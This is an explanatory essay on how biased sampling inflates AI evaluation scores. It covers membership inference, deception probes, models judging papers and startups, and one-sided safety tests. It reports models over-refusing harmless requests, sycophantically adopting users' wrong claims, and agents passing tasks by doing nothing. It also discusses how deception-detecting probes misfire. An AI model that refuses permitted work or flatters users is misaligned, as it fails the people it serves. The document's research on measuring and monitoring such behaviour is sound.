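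Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that the two parts of a collection will differ if developers split it first and then remove duplicates from only one part. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it at random puts both parts through the same process.

### Benchmarks from late 2025 and 2026

Some newer test sets still have this flaw. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) tested blind methods on recent sets of texts and images. On WikiMIA-24, an update that also separates the groups by date, the blind method had an AUROC of 0.999 and the best attack 0.998. On a set that compares real photographs with AI-generated images, the blind method scored 0.999 and the best attack 0.84. The attack did better than the blind method on WikiMIA-hard, 0.64 to 0.58, so some of its success there may be real. On LAION-MI's images, a blind method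 found 1.1% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, which is close to chance. The clues that Das and colleagues found in that set were all in the captions.

Wang and colleagues separated members from non-members using the random shuffle that developers usually apply to the data before training a model. Some developers publish both the shuffled order and copies of the model saved during training. For a copy saved partway through the first pass over the data, the examples before that point are members and those after it are non-members, so the shuffle assigns examples to the two groups at random. On this split of the Pile, blind methods had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.51. Six published attacks on five models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, also stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, and none was significantly better than chance.

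Models may still retain information about individual texts. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which attacks that used much more compute did succeed, after the researchers trained many reference models for comparison. Wang and colleagues' method works only for models whose developers publish the training data and its order, which rules out most commercial models.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) also cover the later stages of training. They used OLMo 2, a family of open models, and chose members to resemble the non-members in wording, length and, where they had the information, date and quality. A search procedure repeatedly swapped texts in and out of the member set to bring its word frequencies closer to those of the non-members. A word counter then had an average AUROC of 0.50.

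The best of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples had an average AUROC of 0.68. It scored 0.59 on data from the first stage of training and 0.78 on data from the middle stage, mainly because curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other texts. In a version of the benchmark where members and non-members no longer matched, the AUROC of some attacks changed by up to 0.42, far more than the gap between the best attack and chance.

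Even the 0.68 may include some effect of the sampling. Shi and colleagues removed non-members that shared more than 20% of their 13-word sequences with the training data, while members share all of theirs. Members may therefore contain more familiar phrases, which lower a model's loss, even if single words are equally frequent in both groups. A word counter would miss this difference because it ignores word order.

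The same doubts apply to tests for leaked benchmark questions. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting such leaks, concludes that the published success of membership inference on language models is largely an artefact of how researchers built the sets of training and non-training texts. A detector that responds to a text's age would tend to flag old benchmarks as leaked and new ones as clean, regardless of what the developers had trained on.

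### Deception probes tested on honest falsehoods

Deception detectors are often probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers train a probe on activations from honest and deceptive answers, but the two sets of answers can differ in more than honesty. If all the deceptive answers are false statements and all the honest ones are true, the probe could learn to recognise false statements instead of deception. It would still do well on a test set with the same two kinds of answer.

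Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two published probes for the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One probe came from examples in which the model had to complete facts honestly or deceptively, and the other from role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues built test items that look deceptive but involve no attempt to mislead the user. In one, the user asks the model to rehearse a play and recite a student's made-up excuse about a grandmother's surgery. In another, the user proposes a game of giving only wrong answers, and the model describes the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines.

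Every item is honest, so each time a probe reports deception, it is a false positive.

| Type of honest text | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong-answers games, counterfactuals, recital | 87% to 100% for both probes |
| Alien persona, paraphrase, translation | below 36% for both probes |
| Medieval peasant persona | 4% for the fact-completion probe, 96% for the role-play probe |

The high rates are good evidence that these probes do not isolate an intention to deceive. But falsehood alone can't explain all of these rates. The recital, paraphrase and translation items all reuse lies from the role-play data, yet the probes reacted much more strongly to the recitals, which cast the model as an actor. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes respond to role-play, to false information or to the subject of deception.

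Some of the low rates are less reassuring than they look. In the published examples, the peasant persona says falsely that the human eye can see evil spirits, but the alien persona says correctly that Russia is the largest country on Earth. If many of the alien's other answers were also true, they didn't test whether a probe can tell an honest falsehood from a lie.

The experiment contains no lies, so it doesn't measure how many the probes detect, and a probe that never reported deception would get a perfect score. The fact-completion probe was trained on activations from unfinished facts, but the stress tests averaged its results over whole answers. This difference may have caused some of the errors. Gupta and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other probes, training data or models.

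How much the errors matter depends on the target population. If 2% of an assistant's honest answers were sarcasm or recitals, a false positive rate of 90% on them would add only 1.8 percentage points to the overall false positive rate. On a website for writing fiction, the same error rate on such answers could make the probe useless.

The stress tests use statements that are false but not deceptive, which seem to have been mostly missing from the probes' training examples. They do not cover the opposite case, statements that are true but meant to mislead. Gupta and colleagues recommend matching deceptive and honest examples on topic, length, tone and style, and adding honest examples that share the surface features of deception.

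### Random assignment, and what to do without it

The most reliable way to avoid sampling bias in tests of membership inference is to decide at random, before training, which texts the model will see. Any difference between members and non-members is then due to chance, even if nobody thought to check for it. Das and colleagues recommend using models that already have such a split, like those trained on the Pile or on random samples from the larger DataComp collections. If a developer also filtered the training texts for quality, evaluators need to apply the same filter to the non-members.

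A publisher who wants to prove that a company used its articles can't randomise the company's training data, but it can randomise what it publishes. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, give the example of adding a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher later measures the model's loss on the real number and on the alternatives it could have drawn. If the model never trained on the real number, that number is no more likely than any other to have a low loss, so:

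false positive rate ≤ k / number of possible alternatives

Here, the publisher accepts any rank from 1 to k as proof, where rank 1 is the number with the lowest loss. If there were 10,000 alternatives and the publisher accepted only rank 1, it would wrongly accuse a developer at most once in 10,000 cases. This guarantee holds even if the publisher doesn't know the rest of the training data, but the publisher has to add the numbers before the developer collects the articles. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the published text, also have to be added before then.

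For articles that are already online, Zhang and colleagues suggest getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which would be extremely unlikely if the text were not in its training data. They reject comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts, because other websites may have quoted the published version. A model could then predict that version better than the drafts without having trained on the article itself.

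When random assignment is impossible, evaluators can run the same audit on a model that never saw the data. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that make predictions from tables of data. The audit queries a model in many ways and uses the responses to judge whether a whole dataset was in its training data. As a control, the paper applied the audit to a model trained only on synthetic tables, but kept the original labels for which datasets counted as training data. Any success had to come from differences between the two groups of datasets.

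The audit had an AUROC of 0.99 for SAP-RPT-1-OSS, compared with 0.69 for the control, which is strong evidence that the model retained information about its training data. For TabDPT, the figures were 0.70 and 0.61, so more than half of the audit's margin over chance was also present for a model that had never seen the data. For Real-TabPFN-2.5, the AUROC was 0.54, slightly below the control's 0.56, so the audit found no sign of membership.

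The size of the excess is harder to interpret than its presence. Subtracting the control's score relies on both models reacting to the differences between the datasets in the same way, and models with different designs may not. A copy of the target model trained without the disputed data would be a better control, but training one is often too expensive, and outsiders usually don't have the data to do it.

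## Testing models as judges of papers, proposals and startups

Some evaluations ask a model to judge quality, for instance by predicting whether a conference accepted a paper or whether a startup succeeded. The successful examples in such a test can easily look more finished than the others, because people keep improving successful work and often abandon the rest. A model that merely penalises unfinished work may then seem to have good judgement.

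### Sources that gave away the decision

*A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang, Ammar and colleagues, 2018) introduced a collection of 14,700 draft papers, each with the decision to accept or reject it, and 10,700 reviews. Simple models predicted the decisions with up to 21% fewer errors than always guessing the more common decision. But the collection combines several sources, and a paper's source can reveal the decision. Most of the papers with reviews come from one machine learning conference, NIPS, and *Structure-Tags Improve Text Classification for Scholarly Document Quality Prediction* (2020) notes that all 2,420 of these NIPS papers had been accepted. *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?* (2021) found that the files for another conference, ICLR 2017, list the committee's final decision among the ordinary reviews, so a model given all of a paper's reviews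 would also be given the decision it is supposed to predict.

*Deep Paper Gestalt*, also from 2018, predicted acceptance from a paper's appearance. It used workshop papers as stand-ins for papers that a computer vision conference had rejected. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) point out in *PaperScorer* that workshop papers are shorter and have different page headers, so a model could separate the two groups by those differences alone.

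### Author names on accepted papers only

ICLR hides authors' names during review. Once the conference accepts a paper, the authors add their names, thank colleagues and make final revisions. For some years, only this revised version is still public, while rejected papers stay online as anonymous submissions.

Konan and colleagues trained models to predict acceptance and audited earlier datasets for signs of this difference. DeepReview is a model that writes reviews, and AI Scientist is Sakana's automated research system, which includes a reviewer. Each cell above the last row gives the percentage of accepted papers with the sign, then the percentage of rejected ones, rounded to whole numbers. The last row uses the unrounded figures to give the score of the best artefact-only rule that uses a single sign, with accepted and rejected papers weighted equally.

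| Sign | DeepReview 2024 | DeepReview 2025 | AI Scientist 2022 | ICLR 2024, uncleaned | ICLR years used in PaperScorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover typesetting code | 79 / 41 | 53 / 38 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Author names | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Institution before the abstract | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 54 / 0 | 51 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Acknowledgements | 16 / 3 | 5 / 3 | 75 / 3 | 74 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
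| Institution in acknowledgements | 4 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 49 / 1 | 32 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Link to code in the abstract | 4 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 23 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Best artefact-only rule | 69% | 58% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 50.4% |

In the AI Scientist set, a rule that accepts any paper with visible author names is almost always right. Konan and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would be right only about 80% of the time on a balanced set, because committees are inconsistent. When two committees at one conference judged the same papers, they disagreed on about 23% of them. A score far above 80% may therefore mean that the judge is exploiting a spurious correlation.

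The audit shows what a model could exploit, but it doesn't show that AI Scientist's reviewer did so. Revisions are a problem as well as names, because authors may have improved a paper after the committee made its decision. A model that reads the final version is then judging a different text from the one the committee judged.

### What remains after the cleaning

Konan and colleagues blanked out the known signs of acceptance (names, institutions and links), but a model that looked at images of the pages still did unusually well on the 2024 papers. Removing an author block leaves a gap, and the introductions of accepted papers still started at a different height on the page from those of rejected papers. The researchers therefore dropped 2024. For the other years, they used the last version before the final one for both accepted and rejected papers.

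This remedy removes the signs in the table, but it doesn't guarantee that the two groups are equally finished. ICLR authors can revise their papers while they discuss them with reviewers, and those with encouraging reviews have more reason to do so. A simple statistical model that used only countable features, such as the number of references, predicted 61.1% of ICLR decisions correctly, compared with 68.3% for the best PaperScorer model. The simple model's strongest predictor of acceptance was length. Longer papers may be more thorough, or their authors may have added more during the review. Researchers could test these explanations by scoring first submissions instead, which are public for both groups from 2020 to 2023.

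The second PaperScorer dataset, from the preprint site arXiv, is more doubtful. Papers count as accepted if they appear in a conference's proceedings, and as rejected if they use a conference's template but never appear there. The accepted papers are in versions uploaded after review. Konan and colleagues removed names and recompiled every paper in an anonymous format, but that can't undo revisions made after review.

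A PaperScorer model trained on this set scored 77.5% on it, 9 points above the best general-purpose model, whereas the lead on ICLR was 2.7 points. The same model scored only 60.7% on ICLR papers. Some of the high score comes from having more training data, since a version trained on about as many papers as the ICLR model scored 71.5%. But on papers from one conference, AAAI, PaperScorer was right nearly 90% of the time, while two leading general models were close to chance. PaperScorer's AAAI result is above the estimated ceiling of 80%, though that estimate is loose and comes from another conference. Length doesn't explain the result, because accepted and rejected AAAI papers are equally long. An undiscovered artefact still seems at least as likely an explanation as exceptional judgement.

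### Harshness and the share of rejected papers

A harsh model's score can also rise or fall depending on the proportion of rejected papers in the test. Konan and colleagues used equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. The last column of the table shows the scores recalculated for a conference that rejects 70% of papers.

| Judge of ICLR papers | Accepted papers it got right | Rejected papers it got right | Balanced test | 70% rejected |
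|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, shown page images | 87% | 40% | 63% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5, working as an agent | 15% | 95% | 55% | 71% |
| PaperScorer, shown page images | 69% | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| A rule that always rejects | 0% | 100% | 50% | 70% |

The agent version of GPT-5.5 scores 8 points lower than the ordinary version on the balanced test but 17 points higher on the conference papers. The two rank papers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69, and differ mainly in how readily they reject them. On the conference papers, the agent scores only one point higher than a rule that rejects every paper.

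Konan and colleagues also found that the general models did well on the papers reviewers rated lowest but poorly on those they rated highest. An overall score wouldn't show this, so evaluators should also report accuracy separately for accepted and rejected papers.

### Papers fixed at a conference date

In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) avoided mixing versions of papers by fixing a date. Working-paper sites provide only the latest version, so they collected papers that the organisers of 2024 finance meetings had posted with the programme. GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, scored each paper four times. The researchers then checked which papers the top three finance journals had published within two years of the meeting.

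Of 276 papers, 18 (6.5%) had been published. A paper that the model scored one standard deviation higher was 2.9 percentage points more likely to have been published. The model's scores for correctness and clear writing predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is correct, but not whether it is important.

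The second half of that conclusion is less certain than the first because there were only 18 published papers. The 95% interval for the significance score's effect runs from about −0.64 to 0.35, compared with an effect of 0.69 for correctness, so a modest benefit is still possible. GPT-5's significance score had a positive effect of 0.39, which was also compatible with zero.

Papers from the same January meeting may also be at different stages. Some may be first drafts, while others have already been through a round of revisions at a journal. The more advanced papers are probably better written, and they have a head start on publication within two years. The model's scores for clarity and correctness may therefore partly measure how far along a paper was. Lu and colleagues controlled for length and for the authors' reputation, but not for how long a paper had been in progress. They point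 out that every paper had already been selected for a conference, which limits how well the results apply to ordinary submissions.

### When outcomes exist only for approved cases

Evaluators often know the outcome only for cases that somebody approved. A bank must grant a loan to learn whether the borrower repays it, and a court must release a defendant to learn whether they offend while awaiting trial. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the difficulty as having to evaluate a new system on data produced by the decisions it is supposed to improve.

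Suppose 1,000 early-stage and 1,000 mature projects apply to an investor, and half of each group would succeed. The investor funds 300 mature projects, of which 180 succeed. Early-stage projects have to look exceptional, so the investor funds only 100, of which 90 succeed. The table shows how model B from the worked example and a lenient model would score on the funded projects. On early-stage projects, the lenient model is right on 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the reverse of model B's rates.

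| | Funded | Succeeded | B is right | The lenient model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 100 | 90 | 18 | 82 |
| Mature | 300 | 180 | 210 | 210 |
| All funded projects | 400 | 270 | 57% | 73% |

Both models have a true accuracy of 60% on the applicants. Because the strict bar has made early-stage projects look strong, B loses points for its harshness, as in Sample 2, and the other model's leniency looks like good judgement.

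The problem resembles verification bias in medicine, but it can be worse. A patient has a disease or doesn't, whether or not anyone does a biopsy. A startup that nobody funded may fail for lack of money, so its failure doesn't show how it would have done with funding. Reweighting the funded projects also assumes that they resemble the rejected ones, which is unlikely if the investor chose well.

One way around the problem is to use differences in leniency between decision-makers. In a 2018 study of bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues started with defendants whom lenient judges had released. They used an algorithm to select the riskiest of these for detention until the release rate matched that of stricter judges, and then compared the crime rates. The comparison is fair if cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. An investment firm could do the same if it assigned applications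 to its partners at random. But the method can only test a model that is stricter than the most lenient partner, because no one knows how the applicants this partner rejected would have done. D'Amour describes more recent methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who demonstrated them on criminal justice data.

### Founder success raised from 1.9% to 9%

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 9,000 anonymised profiles of startup founders, each described as they were before founding the company. It covers only companies that had raised money, so it tests choices among startups that investors had already approved. A founder counts as successful if the company was sold or went public for more than $500 million, or raised more than that amount. A founder counts as unsuccessful if the company raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start but had no such success or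 substantial further funding within eight years.

In reality, about 1.9% of such founders succeed. VCBench raises this to 9% so that there are enough successes to measure. To compare models with investors, Chen and colleagues adjusted investors' real-world precision (the share of their picks that succeed) to match the benchmark. Leading venture capital firms have a precision of 5.6%, or 2.9 times the real-world base rate, so the researchers multiplied the benchmark's 9% by 2.9 to get 26%.

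Precision doesn't scale that way, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations. If a firm keeps picking the same share of successes and the same share of failures, its odds of a correct pick change in proportion to the base odds:

odds at 9% = odds at 1.9% × (0.09 / 0.91) / (0.019 / 0.981)

The last part is a factor of about 5.1. A precision of 5.6% is equivalent to odds of 0.059, and multiplying by this factor gives odds of 0.303, or a precision of 23%. The table applies this calculation in both directions. The investors' figures at 1.9% and the models' figures at 9% are as reported, and the rest are calculated. The Random Forest is a conventional statistical model, explained below.

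| | Precision if 1.9% succeed | Precision if 9% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, a startup accelerator | 3.2% | 14% |
| Leading venture capital firms | 5.6% | 23% |
| Random Forest | 6.2% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 7.4% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22% | 59% |

Linear scaling had therefore overstated the investors' performance. The corrected comparison is still unfair, because investors can only back companies that come to them and accept their money, while a model chooses freely from a list. A model can also raise its precision by making very few picks. DeepSeek-V3's results imply that it chose only 42 of the 9,000 founders, 24 of them correctly.

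Chen and colleagues therefore rank models by F0.5, a score that combines precision with recall (the share of all successes that a model finds) and gives precision more weight. GPT-4o came first with 25.1. DeepSeek-V3 scored 11.8, barely more than the 11.0 that a model would get by picking every founder.

The calculation also assumes that the successes and failures in the benchmark are typical. Chen and colleagues estimate that the population contains 45,000 startups, and at 1.9% about 855 of those would be successes. VCBench has 810 successes and 8,190 failures, so it seems to include nearly all of the successes but only about a fifth of the failures. Founders who failed may have left thinner records online, so the failures in the benchmark may not be typical. The researchers also removed founders whom models had identified from their anonymised profiles at least twice, which probably excluded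 some of the most famous successes.

Simple models do about as well as the best language models on this benchmark. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) turned each profile into 42 features, such as the ranking of the founder's university and any companies the founder had sold. A Random Forest, which averages many decision trees, reached an F0.5 of 24.6 on the public half of the data. Unlike GPT-4o, it was trained on labelled founders, but its result still shows that a language model could score about 25 without a deep understanding of business.

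The paper also calls its model roughly 13 times better than the average venture capital fund. That figure is the model's precision of 25.1%, on a test set with a 9% success rate, divided by the real-world success rate of 1.9%. With a base rate of 1.9% for both, the model is about 3.2 times better.

### Proposal pairs on which researchers were confident

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Comparing proposals in pairs removes the effect of a judge's general harshness, since marking both down doesn't change which one scores higher. But the pairs are a highly selected sample.

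Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers judged the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing them with a partner. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They used no proposal in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, each labeled with the proposal that researcher scored higher. Other researchers agreed with the label 77% of the time, and the best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

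The next table shows how often researchers agreed with those in the other discussion group about proposals for the same question.

| Judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, at least two points apart | 83% |

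On an ordinary pair of proposals, then, researchers agree about as often as they would by chance. The 77% covers only pairs that one of them found clear, and a model's 60% on those pairs is likewise weak evidence of how it would do on the rest. Baig and colleagues also used agreement between researchers both to justify the filters and as the human score, which probably makes 77% somewhat too high.

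The selection of pairs doesn't fully account for the models' errors, though. A capable judge should find a pair easy when one proposal is clearly better, but on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' judgements supported the label, Fable 5 agreed with the label only 64% of the time.

Discussion also gives people an advantage. The researchers who supplied the labels and those who supplied the human score had all discussed the proposals with a partner, while the models worked alone. Averaging two partners' earlier scores did not raise agreement, so discussion did more than average out noise. It may have corrected misreadings, which caused 17% of the disagreements. The models therefore did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals. Comparing them with a researcher working alone would require scoring the researchers' first judgements against the same 92 labels, and the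 study doesn't report that score.

Several smaller choices affect the gap as well:

- Seven pairs on which the other researchers tied don't count towards the human score. With half credit for each, as a model gets when it is undecided, 77% becomes 75%.
- For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where someone had scored both, agreement was 83%.
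- One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the test partly measures agreement with that person's taste.
- Four proposals appear in 40 of the pairs. Without those pairs, the human score is about 70% and Fable 5's is 62%. With 52 pairs left, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

Fable 5's lead over the other models is also uncertain. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's improvement from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer is better evidence that it has some skill.

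### Why Fable 5 reached 69% on some pairs

The two proposals answer different research questions in 74 of the pairs and the same question in the other 18. Baig and colleagues ran each pair both with the questions shown and with them hidden. Fable 5's headline figure of 60% combines the results for both kinds of pairs under both conditions.

| | Questions shown | Questions hidden | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
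| Different questions (74 pairs) | 69% | 61% | 76% |
| Same question (18 pairs) | 31% | 47% | 82% |

Baig and colleagues attribute this to models paying too much attention to how well a proposal answers its question, which the instructions tell them to ignore. When two proposals answer the same question, this is an obvious way to compare them. The models' written reasons relied on it for 42% of same-question pairs, compared with 5% of pairs with different questions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. Nothing else changed, so this is good evidence for the explanation, despite the small number of pairs.

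But it doesn't explain why Fable 5 did better on the other 74 pairs when it could see the questions. Proposals for different questions also differ in topic, and a researcher may simply value one area of safety research more than another. Part of the 69% could then come from guessing which topic the researcher prefers. A partial-input baseline could test this by giving the model only the two questions. (Across the five models, hiding the questions made no difference on these pairs, so the effect may be peculiar to Fable 5 or due to chance.)

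### How to audit a suspected attribute

An evaluator who suspects that an attribute such as project stage is distorting a score can check it in three steps:

1. Record how each case entered the test set, including its source, its version, who approved it and who decided the outcome label.
2. Count the cases in each cell and score the artefact-only rule.
3. Compare the model's accuracy on cases that had the same outcome but differ in the attribute.

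Only the first step can reveal selection that happened before the evaluator saw the data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks dataset makers to state who chose the labels and how they assigned them, and to flag labels that depended on individuals' discretion. For papers, the record should also show whether each file is the first submission, a revision or the final version.

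In Sample 1 of the worked example, the artefact-only rule scores 90%. This shows that harshness could raise a model's score on the sample, but not that it raised model B's. Splitting B's accuracy by stage alone would still be misleading, because B gets high accuracy on early-stage projects by rejecting nearly all of them, and most of those in the sample failed.

Comparing projects with the same outcome removes this effect. Among the successes, B is right on 1 of 10 early-stage projects and 63 of 90 mature ones. If stage made no difference, B's 64 correct answers would be spread at random over the 100 successes, and the chance that at most one fell on an early-stage project would be about 0.0004 (Fisher's exact test). Among the failures, B is right on 81 of 90 early-stage projects and 7 of 10 mature ones. This also fits a bias against early-stage projects, but a gap at least that large in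 the same direction would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

Ten early successes were enough here only because the gap was so wide. If B had been right on five of them, the probability would have been about 0.18, and the evaluator would have needed more cases. An evaluator who tests many attributes also needs a stricter threshold.

Even a real gap needs an explanation. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that a difference in performance between groups can result from biased labels, selection or confounding. For example, if early-stage projects had to pass a stricter bar, their successes may be unusually easy to recognise, so the comparison would understate B's harshness. Mature successes may also come with better evidence, such as revenue, in which case some of the gap is reasonable.

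Evaluators can control for more variables by comparing early and late versions of the same work. For papers that ICLR accepted between 2020 and 2023, the first submission, the revision and the final version are all public. A model could judge each version separately, much as Thorne and colleagues had models review altered and unaltered grant proposals. If it accepts many more final versions than first submissions, experts could compare the two without knowing which is which, and judge whether the revisions improved the research or only its presentation.

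## Safety tests that reward a reflex, from 2022

A judge that rejects every paper scores well if most of the papers in the test were rejected, and some safety tests reward a reflex even more. In a one-sided test set, the same response is right every time, so a model that always gives it scores 100% without judging anything. For example, a model that always refuses looks safe if every request is harmful, and a model that never gives way to the user looks honest if the user is always wrong. The problem is milder in a partly one-sided test, where an agent that does nothing still passes often if that is often the right action.

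A one-sided test set is a confounded sample in which some combinations of features have no examples. It may contain harmful requests with alarming words, for example, but no harmless requests with the same words. Reweighting can't make up for missing examples, so evaluators have to add matched cases in which the opposite response is right, and report a separate score for each kind of case.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

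For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, then edited them slightly to produce 200 unsafe contrasts. One pair contrasts killing a Python process with killing a person. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions, including one about where to buy a can of coke. A small Mistral model fully refused fewer than 1% of them, but complied with even the most unsafe requests. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions and all but one of the unsafe ones. After criticism that included an early version of this work, Meta dropped Llama 2's system prompt, which cut its full refusals of safe questions to 14%. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extended the approach to 580 prompts and to longer conversations.

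*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) applied it to biological research, using 47 sets of three protein-design requests. In each set, the harmless version concerns a human protein, the dual-use version concerns one from a dangerous pathogen or a toxin, and the third version is borderline. The table shows how often some of the 19 models refused, with the two reflexes added for comparison.

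| Model or reflex | Refused, dual-use | Refused, harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 3.8% | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.7% | 57.9% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 78.7 |
| Always answers | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A test with only the dual-use requests would have ranked Kimi above Grok and shown no change between the two versions of Claude Opus. The difference between the refusal rates reveals any reflex, since even a model that refuses at random scores zero on average.

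The ranking still depends on which requests count as harmful. The dual-use requests have a legitimate research purpose, so answering one isn't clearly wrong. On 15 requests with no such purpose, Gemini refused 96% of the time. Replacing the dual-use requests with these raises its difference to 92 points, second only to Grok's 97. Weidener and colleagues caution that the Claude results describe Anthropic's service, which may filter requests separately from the model.

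The choice of harmless requests matters just as much. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for its June 2026 model Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Both results can be correct because they apply to different populations of prompts.

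Developers now often report both kinds of error. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, responded harmlessly to a high proportion of harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

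In τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests, such as changing a flight. Some tasks are deliberately impossible because the airline's rules forbid the change, and the agent should leave the booking alone. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns empty responses, so it can't look up a ticket or read the rules. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

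*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores for stronger models on 50 airline tasks. If the idle agent's 38% is for the same 50 tasks, it passed 19 of them. The table shows what the overall scores imply, on that assumption, about the two kinds of task.

| Agent | Overall | Passes among the 19 tasks | Passes among the other 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle agent | 38% | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 0 to 19 | 8 to 27 |
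| GPT-5 | 30% | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 |
| o3 | 20% | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

Opus 4.1's success rate on the tasks that require action could be from 26% to 87%. GPT-5 scored below the idle agent, so it must have failed at least four tasks that it would have passed by doing nothing.

Evaluators can fix this by pairing each forbidden change with a permitted one, such as the same request for a refundable ticket, and scoring the two groups separately. They can also require the agent to explain why it can't make the forbidden change, which an agent that does nothing can't do.

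Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark makers, some of whom now test an idle agent themselves. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated everyday tasks, an agent that gave one uninformative reply and used no tools passed none of 397 tasks. This shows that an agent can't pass those tasks by doing nothing, but a benchmark could also get this result by leaving out tasks where the agent should hold back, and it would then reward agents that always act.

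### Users who are sometimes right

In 2022, Perez and colleagues documented sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) at scale. Researchers have since measured it mostly by challenging models' correct answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) notes that most of these studies count only the correct answers that models abandon. The table uses a hypothetical careful model to show how that count can mislead.

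| | User wrong: keeps its right answer | User right: accepts the correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always adopts the user's answer | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Careful model | 85% | 80% | 82.5% |

If the user is always wrong, the stubborn model scores 15 points higher than the careful one. Africa and Mani (2026) used a test like this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, training models on arithmetic exchanges in which the user's answer was always correct, then testing them only with users who were wrong. Most of the methods they studied increased sycophancy on this test. If a method had reduced it, the test couldn't have shown whether the model had learned to check the arithmetic or just to disagree with the user.

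Training against sycophancy can produce such stubbornness. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. The paper's proposed method, which rewards careful reasoning, raised acceptance to between 64.8% and 79.6%.

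Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar trade-off in newer models. They added a claim to each question and attributed it either to the user or to a source such as an expert or a textbook. In half of the questions, the claim corrected a wrong answer the model had given, and in the other half it contradicted a right one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes Opus look much less sycophantic. But Opus also adopted only 27% of the claims from the more credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

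Neither model looks well calibrated. Half of the claims were right, so Opus accepted at most 54% of the right ones from credible sources, and Sonnet accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Instructing models to resist the user also made them less willing to follow other sources, which the instructions didn't mention.

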